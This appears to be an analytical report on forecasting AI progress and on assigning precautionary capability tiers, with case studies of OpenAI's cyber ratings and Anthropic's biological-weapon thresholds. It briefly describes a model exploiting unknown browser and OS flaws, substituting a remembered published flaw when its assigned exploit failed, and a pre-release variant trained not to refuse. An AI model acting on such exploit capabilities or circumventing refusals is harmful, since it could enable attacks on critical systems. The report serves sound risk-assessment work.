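|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast scored 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, so both would have done far better by answering 50%.

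Improvements in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the specialists' at about 1 in 500.

Forecasters made the same error in an earlier experiment, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues recount that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and that the results fell at the far end of the range they had thought possible. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

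Specialists forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This suggests that some of their advantage on AI came from optimism about their own field rather than knowledge.

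Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, which suited these rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not beat the trend rule.

### Two forecasts about biology

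Forecasters were also years too late in predicting AI's performance on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median estimate was after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

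TIME reported that the respondents answered between December 2024 and February 2025. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had found that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team. OpenAI had announced o3 in December, while the survey was open. Most respondents therefore forecast this capability more than five years too late. They were not told that a researcher at SecureBio was already testing AI systems for it.

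The date mattered because the same respondents expected the capability to make an epidemic more likely. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Anyone who combined these estimates with the forecast date would have concluded that the extra risk was years away.

A second study found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which beginners tried to complete three linked tasks with or without AI. The forecasts are group medians, and the last column is calculated from them.

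| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All the forecasts of success with AI were much too high. The superforecasters came closest, but their forecast of 16% would have meant about 12 successes among the 77 people with AI, and there were four. The virologists were furthest off. However, no difference between groups was statistically significant, and this ranking of the groups held in only a little over three quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew.

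The virologists' forecasts look better when judged by ratios. They expected AI to raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. Most of the virologists' error was in judging beginners, perhaps because techniques they use every day had come to seem easy. However, a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide, and the trial's wide 95% interval includes all three forecast ratios.

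The two studies are consistent if forecasters underrated how well AI answers questions about laboratory work and overrated how much those answers help beginners do the work. A tier based on a written test and a tier based on laboratory success would then need corrections in opposite directions.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They now expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a repeat of the same size, a success rate of 7% would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. The forecasters agreed more closely than a trial of that size could measure, probably because they had all adjusted to the same result.

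### A survey that came closer

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which 421 people answered between 30 November and 20 January. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

Nearly three quarters of the respondents reported some professional or academic experience with AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. The respondents also expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

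| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
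| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of the original seven tasks. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was clearly too high. Some respondents had argued that developers trained their models specifically for this test, and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of their curve. Both arguments were reasonable, but together they led to a median close to the test's practical ceiling. Respondents also expected much more public concern about technology than there was.

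The FrontierMath forecast was accurate largely because of the survey's timing. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The previous best score was 2%, and Binksmith and colleagues put o3's at 24%, an unconfirmed estimate that allowed for the cost of running it. That already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, so their median was too low within weeks. The final median of 40% also includes people who had seen o3's result and raised their forecasts.

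The survey also does not show that people who expect fast AI progress forecast better, since respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Its forecasts covered only one year, whereas the Olympiad result came three years after the 2022 tournament.

Some of the questions were about the tiers in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which rated dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a higher level by the end of 2025. They gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both levels rose. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

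Whether that 30% forecast counted as a mistake depended on how the organisers resolved the question. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved because the new version tracked these threats differently. Epoch AI later resolved it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old description of "high". This gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.49, whereas it would have had no score if the question had been left unresolved. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework, and nobody could score the forecasts for that category.

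The median forecast can be accurate even when individual forecasters are overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini ran a separate survey of AI forecasts and found signs of this overconfidence. An expert asked for a best estimate and a range may therefore give a good estimate but too narrow a range, as some experts in Cooke's studies did.

### LEAP, a panel that answers every month

Most of these studies questioned people once or twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked the same panel new questions in regular waves since mid-2025, which should eventually let researchers track how experts change their minds.

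In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The same questions were answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Panellists also write down their reasons, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

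Panellists state both what they expect and how uncertain they are, which allowed Murphy and colleagues to separate two sources of variation in the forecasts. About half came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A table showing only the spread of the experts' best estimates would therefore omit roughly half of the uncertainty.

Many of LEAP's questions have deadlines in 2030 or later, and the Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel as of late November 2026. Early signs suggest that the experts' forecasts are again too low. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the panel's fourth wave, notes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

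One forecast may already be testable. In the fifth wave, panellists estimated when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median years as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. If parity is close enough to outperforming them, all three groups' median forecasts were too late.

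Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions how much it means for an AI system to match superforecasters on ForecastBench. For some questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current price on a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough answers to test had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none had clearly beaten it. One AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it, but their similar scores near the market price are weak evidence that either adds much to the market's judgement.

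### How wording moves the date

Nobody can yet measure the accuracy of forecasts about capabilities that are decades away, but researchers can test whether experts are consistent by asking them the same question in different words. The research group AI Impacts has done this in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

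Some of the researchers estimated when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of that by 2116. Both questions were about what would be technically possible, not what employers would adopt.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people could also do every job. The researchers' forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than their date for every task, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps they pictured a list of tests when asked about "every task" and a nurse or a plumber at work when asked about "every occupation". Whatever the reason, the researchers as a group did not have one stable date for human-level AI.

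Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Respondents who gave the chance that an event would happen within a fixed number of years implied later dates than those who named the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. For instance, a researcher asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% might name one 20 years away, but give only a 30% chance when asked about the next 20 years. AI Impacts used both forms and combined the answers, which gives a date between the two but doesn't show which form is more accurate.

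Forecast dates also shifted between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The date for all tasks had hardly changed in the previous six years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so a large revision was reasonable. The 13-year shift is still less than a fifth of the gap between tasks and occupations, so comparing the date for occupations in one survey with the date for tasks in another would mostly measure the change of wording.

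The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) objected to presenting these results as probabilities, because the panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

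A share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, experts who expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" could all have been nearly certain that another scenario would get the most votes. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's launch post, the institute changed the wording of its report in response to this point.

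Conditions attached to a date can also get lost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI, under a demanding definition, at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability that it arrives before 2100 was 80%. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so without the assumption, the date with a 50% chance is later than 2050.

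### Errors about the present and errors about the future

A forecaster can be wrong about what AI can do today or about how fast it will improve. Let $F_0$ be the score she thinks AI has now, $F$ her forecast, and $A_0$ and $A$ the true values. Her error is then

$$A - F = (A_0 - F_0) + \left[(A - A_0) - (F - F_0)\right]$$

The first bracket is her error about the present and the second her error about the change.

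In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best Cybench score was 62%, 20 points below the result of 82%. Ten of those points match an error in the starting figure. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The other ten points arose because respondents expected a gain of 27 points from 35%, while the actual gain from 45% was 37 points.

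The error in the revenue forecast can be split in a similar way. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast. The outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of about 1.36, and faster growth than expected accounts for about 1.4. Both calculations assume that respondents started from the survey's figures, which some may not have done.

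The virology forecast was wrong mostly about what AI could already do. The respondents had no test result for any AI system, and they were guessing how much further AI had to improve when almost no improvement was needed. The forecasts of the laboratory trial were also about existing AI, since the beginners used models that already existed. In 2022 no AI system was near a gold medal, so the Olympiad forecast was instead wrong about progress over the next three years.

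An organiser can prevent many errors about what AI systems can already do by testing current systems shortly before questioning the experts and giving everyone the results. In the virology study, this would have taken one test run. It would not correct mistaken expectations about the pace of progress, but it would keep a mistaken starting point from adding to the error.

### Why forecasts of test scores were often too low

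One explanation is that forecasters update slowly. Steinhardt's superforecasters were still too low in the second year, even after seeing in the first how fast scores could rise. The AI Impacts dates are weaker evidence, because a single large shift in a year with important news does not show that people were slow to react. Such caution may be reasonable. In most fields, assuming that things will go on roughly as before works well, as the success of the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament shows. AI benchmarks are an exception, and a generalist may need several surprises to learn this.

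Poor knowledge of current systems explains the virology forecast better. Most of the experts were biology or biosecurity researchers who had no particular reason to follow what the newest models could do. Even a well-informed expert will have outdated information if the latest results are not yet public.

Forecasters also go wrong when they assume that a benchmark score will keep rising by the same number of points each year. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and flat near the ceiling. Suppose a system starts at 5% and its odds of answering correctly grow about 7.4-fold every year. Its yearly scores are then 5%, 28%, 74% and 96%. A forecaster who sees the first gain of 23 points and adds another 23 predicts 51% for the following year, far below the actual 74%. One who sees the next gain of 46 points and adds another 46 predicts 120%, which is impossible.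 The first mistake resembles the forecasts for MATH, and the second resembles the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasts are also harder to score once a test is saturated, meaning that systems score close to its ceiling. When the best systems are at 96%, anyone who predicted "almost everything right" will look accurate, including people who misjudged how much further the systems had advanced.

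#### The objection from practical use

Some people doubt that experts who underestimated test scores also underestimated capability. They think scores rose faster than practical ability, so experts who expected slow progress may have been wrong only about the tests. The laboratory trial supports this, since the models matched specialists on written virology questions but gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. Epoch AI similarly argues that a high score on RE-Bench doesn't show that AI can do AI research, because the benchmark's tidy tasks with quick feedback are quite unlike research on millions of lines of code.

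The revenue result, by contrast, suggests that the gains on tests brought some practical benefit. Customers paid the three companies nearly twice as much as an unusually bullish group had expected, and such spending would be hard to explain otherwise. But revenue also depends on prices and marketing, and people may pay for a tool that saves them an hour a day even if it can't do their jobs.

The record therefore supports moving forecast dates earlier only for tiers whose descriptors refer to benchmark scores. Forecasts of these scores made several years ahead by people outside AI have usually been too late. For tiers that refer to practical work, few forecasts have resolved, and they err in both directions. Making every expert's date a few years earlier would have made the forecasts of the laboratory trial less accurate.

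### Whether expertise improved accuracy

Knowledge of AI helped people forecast results on AI benchmarks, both in the 2022 tournament and in the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, although optimism may explain some of the advantage in the tournament. Knowledge of the subject a test covers helped much less. In the virology study, 59% of the 46 experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but the group as a whole did not foresee that a capability was about to appear.

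Forecasting skill was most useful for predicting the results of the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues ranked the 77 forecasters on 12 questions with known answers. Superforecasters made up 39% of the group, but the 15 most accurate forecasters included 10 superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. On the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters' general skill did not make up for their limited knowledge of AI.

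This is a reason to use a mixed panel when a tier depends on AI in a specialised field. A virologist can say which laboratory steps beginners tend to fail, an AI researcher knows what the newest models can do, and a superforecaster is likely to ask how often such trials find a large effect. None of these studies tested whether such a panel forecasts more accurately than its best member.

A forecaster's good short-term record may not make their distant forecasts more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions of its tournament with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of long-term views. Giving the accurate forecasters more weight would have done little to settle disagreements about those risks.

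## Choosing a tier when the evidence is incomplete

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before release, when no one yet knows whose forecasts were right. It therefore needs two tiers. The *best-estimate tier* is the most likely one given the evidence. The *working tier* is the one people use for decisions, and they may set it higher as a precaution. If experts see an 80% chance that a system belongs in tier 2 and a 20% chance that it belongs in tier 3, the best estimate is tier 2, but the developer might still apply tier 3 safeguards.

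### The cost rule

Whether the developer should do so depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the system belongs in the higher of two tiers. Let $H$ be the cost of rating it too high, such as needless delays and restrictions, and $L$ the cost of rating it too low, such as harm that safeguards would have prevented. Using the higher tier has an expected cost of $(1-p)H$, and using the lower one has an expected cost of $pL$. The higher tier is the better choice when

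$$(1-p)H < pL$$

Adding $pH$ to both sides gives $H < p(H+L)$, so the rule is to use the higher tier when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+L}$$

With costs of 1 and 9, the cut-off is 10%. In the example, $p$ is 20%, so choosing tier 3 has an expected cost of 0.8 and choosing tier 2 has an expected cost of 1.8. The developer should use tier 3, even though the system is four times as likely to belong in tier 2.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and people will often dispute it.

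| Cost of rating too high | Cost of rating too low | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |

People who disagree about how much worse it is to rate a capability too low than too high may still agree on the tier. If $p$ is the probability that the higher tier is correct, they should choose it when rating too low is more than $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as rating too high. At a probability of 20% this threshold is 4, so someone who puts the ratio at 9 and someone who puts it at 99 should both choose the higher tier. At 2% the threshold is 49, so they should choose different tiers.

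The cut-off also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A delay mostly hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. If the developer counts only one of the nine units of harm, its cut-off rises from 10% to 50%. It could then follow the rule honestly and still apply safeguards much too late for everyone else.

Sometimes the cautious choice is the lower tier. In the boiler row in the first section, Model K has a 75% chance of being in tier 3 or above. Suppose a landlord wants to rely on Model K instead of calling an engineer. Rating it too high could leave tenants with a dangerous boiler, and rating it too low would lead to an unnecessary visit. If the first error is nine times as bad as the second, the cut-off for treating Model K as tier 3 is 90%, so the landlord should treat it as tier 2. A regulator worried about misuse could start from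 the same probabilities and choose a higher working tier.

The rule assumes that someone has to choose now, although more testing may be possible. In the example with a 20% probability, a perfect test would remove an expected cost of 0.8, so it is worth running one that costs up to that much, and using the higher tier in the meantime. The rule also assumes that the safeguards work. If they would prevent only half the harm, $L$ falls from 9 to 4.5 and the cut-off rises to 18%. It treats the costs as fixed for as long as the rating applies, although a week's delay has a lower cost than a year's. Finally, it assumes that the probability is well calibrated. Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, so a panel's 5% probability for a tier defined by such scores may be too low.

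### OpenAI's cyber ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models that reach its "High" or "Critical" capability levels. Before it rated any model High for cybersecurity, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach that level.

The first such rating came on 5 February 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A High model removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It relied on three tests: solving hacking-competition problems, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and attacking a simulated network in several steps. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for High.

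The model improved most clearly on the simulated network, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, solved 8. The two did equally well on the hacking problems, and the newer model scored 90% on the web applications, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and had used the web test to measure consistency. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges in that test, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. If the web test decided the tier, luck may have helped determine which model was the first to count as High.

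The security company Irregular, an outside tester, found less reason for a higher rating. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and it clearly beat GPT-5.2-Codex on only one of three other sets of challenges. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. The cost rule can justify such a decision, but "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 2% or 40%. With costs of 1 and 9, only the 40% probability would justify the higher tier.

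Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who read only that sentence would have taken "high" to be a best estimate, when it was a working tier.

Six months later, OpenAI was in the same position one tier higher. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI cited internal tests from the previous few days and "expert assessments", but did not publish any scores or name the experts. It paused internal work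 on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, so the working tier affected the model's development well before any customer could use it. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

By 1 September OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI doubted the score because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used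 two previously unreported flaws.

The strongest evidence came from expert-led assessments, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. This is a demonstration, whereas in February OpenAI had only been unable to rule out the higher level for GPT-5.3-Codex. Two systems are not "many" critical systems, so the Critical rating still requires assuming that Astra would do as well against others. That assumption seems modest compared with the one needed for GPT-5.3-Codex.

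### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds in this field. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make known weapons. CB-2 concerns developing new ones, which takes rare expertise. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, which summarises its safety tests, that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

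The CB-1 rating is a working tier, based on Anthropic's reasoning that Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as having the capability. In its summary for another September model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold. It took a similar precaution in 2025, applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model would give a dangerous degree of help, according to an online summary of that model's *System card*. A table could therefore list a series of models at CB-1 even if none of them had been shown to have the capability.

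For CB-2, Anthropic gave more weight to experts than to test scores. Opus 5.5 performed about as well across the evaluations as Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Specialists who probed Opus 5.5 found the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It produced few new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made mistakes that users without expertise did not notice. Relying on specialists makes sense here, because they can recognise a poor research idea that an automated test might miss. But Anthropic's summary doesn't include the number of specialists or their level of agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

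The wording of the threshold matters too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed its description of CB-2, which earlier was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer wording requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but taken literally the newer wording is harder to meet, since a model might help such a team a great deal without replacing its experts. The weaknesses in Opus 5.5 are good evidence that it falls short of the newer wording and weaker evidence that it falls short of the older one. A table should therefore record which version the raters used.

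Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 but gave it wider biology safeguards than it gave Claude Opus 5, which it also treats as CB-1. The wider safeguards restrict research abilities that people could use for good or harm. Anthropic had applied the same safeguards to Claude Fable 5 in June, when it judged the underlying model to be below CB-2 but considered that judgement much less clear than earlier ones.

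The cost rule has only two options, and a measure between them can be better than either. Suppose the costs are again 1 and 9, and there is an 8% chance that a model belongs in the higher tier. The lower tier has an expected cost of 0.72 and the higher one 0.92. A partial safeguard that costs 0.3 when it isn't needed and prevents 60% of the harm when it is has an expected cost of

$$0.92 \times 0.3 + 0.08 \times 9 \times 0.4 \approx 0.56$$

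For AI research, Anthropic published a number that outsiders can compare with later results. It expects a model that could replace its researchers to score 85% on a test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Anthropic also said it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. It may soon find that hard to repeat, because METR's later investigation of its internal research found that progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

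As of late November 2026, the latest rating in the hub appears to be for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October. Anthropic treats it as CB-1 based on automated tests alone, and placed it below CB-2 mainly because more capable models are also below CB-2. Such comparisons save work but can miss an isolated strength. Haiku 5.5, for example, did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test, though it struggled to use that ability.

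### Who assigns the tier

In all these cases the developer rated its own model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership reviewed the cyber results of earlier models and decided that none had reached High. A developer's staff know the model best and can test it long before release, but they work for a company that loses money when a rating delays a product. The Georgetown research centre CSET (2025) warns that commercial interests can make companies less cautious when they choose how much risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to set their criteria in advance, so that they cannot relax the criteria just before a release. A company may also have a reason to rate a model too high, because calling it too dangerous for general release advertises how capable it is.

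In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had chosen the right safeguards for that model, but that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. A correct rating is only weak evidence that the rating process is reliable, especially when the model was not close to the boundary between tiers.

Invited experts can judge things that tests miss, but the developer chooses them and writes their questions. Experts can also help set the boundary between tiers. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts before setting provisional cut-offs for three new tests related to its Critical level for biology. On one test, on predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, the cut-off was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. Experts should give their cut-offs before they see any scores, because someone who knows a model's score also knows which cut-offs would delay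 its release.

Outside evaluators don't sell the model, but they need the developer's permission to test it before release, and those that depend on the developer for future access have a reason to soften their criticism. The kind of access matters as much as the date, because a refusal can hide an ability if the tester sees only the public version. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of Astra with OpenAI's filters switched off, including a version trained not to refuse requests. Readers should also check what the evaluator examined. METR's tests of Opus 5.5 supported Anthropic's conclusion about AI research, but they are not evidence for its rating on weapons.

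Government institutes can compare models from rival companies and may know things about attackers that they cannot share. The institutes also have conflicts of interest, for instance if a minister wants a domestic company to succeed. In August OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra, but it cited no government result when it explained the Critical rating in September. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should be able to verify and enforce developers' commitments, because thresholds differ between companies and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

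Dividing up the decision would reduce these conflicts. Testers and experts could estimate the probability that the higher tier is correct, and a public body could decide beforehand how much worse it is to choose a tier that is too low than one that is too high, since the public would bear much of the harm. If the body has decided that it is nine times as bad, the higher tier applies whenever the probability is above 10%, so a panel estimate of 15% settles the choice. This would also remove the temptation for an expert who wants strict safeguards to say 40% while believing 15%.

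The experts' disagreements should be public as well. OpenAI's August and September posts on Astra each gave a single conclusion and did not report whether anyone disagreed. According to CSET, companies under the EU's Code should let staff challenge risk decisions and must not retaliate against those who take concerns to the authorities. But companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only in some circumstances, so outsiders may never hear of a challenge. A table could show the dissent without revealing anything useful to an attacker: "Nine experts; median 12%, range 2% to 45%. Three would have used the lower tier because the model failed every test against active defences." If the cut-off were 10%, readers could see that the decision was close.

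### Precaution and the historical record

Precautionary ratings can make a table unreliable as a record of what AI could do and when. OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity when it could no longer rule that level out, and its first Critical rating 208 days later, when it concluded that a model had reached Critical. Counting from one "cannot rule out" judgement to the next gives 183 days. Neither figure measures how fast AI moved up a level, because the February announcement of the High rating did not establish that any model had reached High.

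The remedy is to publish both tiers. This is how the ratings in this section would look, based on what the two companies announced:

| Model and date (2026) | Best-estimate tier | Working tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber, February | Not given | High |
| Astra, cyber, 7 August | Not given | Critical, during development |
| Astra, cyber, 1 September | Critical | Critical |
| Opus 5.5, known weapons, September | Not given | CB-1 |
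| Opus 5.5, new weapons, September | Below CB-2 | Below CB-2, with some extra safeguards |

The gaps in the middle column show the limit of this remedy. Once a company has decided to apply the safeguards, it has little reason to estimate whether the model needs them. Whoever compiles the table would have to ask for that estimate separately or get it from an outside panel.

Critics on the other side object to waiting for proof at all. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to its Critical rating for Astra. If it had waited for that rating before tightening security, staff would have kept working with a Critical model under the old controls. Other evidence takes much longer to gather, as it did in the laboratory trial of beginners in biology. For some dangerous capabilities, the first convincing proof could be a successful attack.

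This objection is right that the working tier should be able to rise on a suspicion, but that is no reason to lower the standard of proof for the best estimate. Even a working tier needs some evidence, because unnecessary safeguards also do harm. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that after the February rating, the company began sending suspicious requests to a less capable model, though it expected this to affect very little traffic. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. If these defenders find fewer flaws as a result, the harm from rating too high goes beyond lost revenue, and $H$ has to include the attacks they would have prevented.

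A precautionary rating should come with a review date and a description of the evidence that would lower it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that evidence might have been repeated failure against simulated networks with active defenders, which OpenAI's test did not yet include. Without such a condition, each new model that is at least as capable as the last gets the same rating or a higher one.
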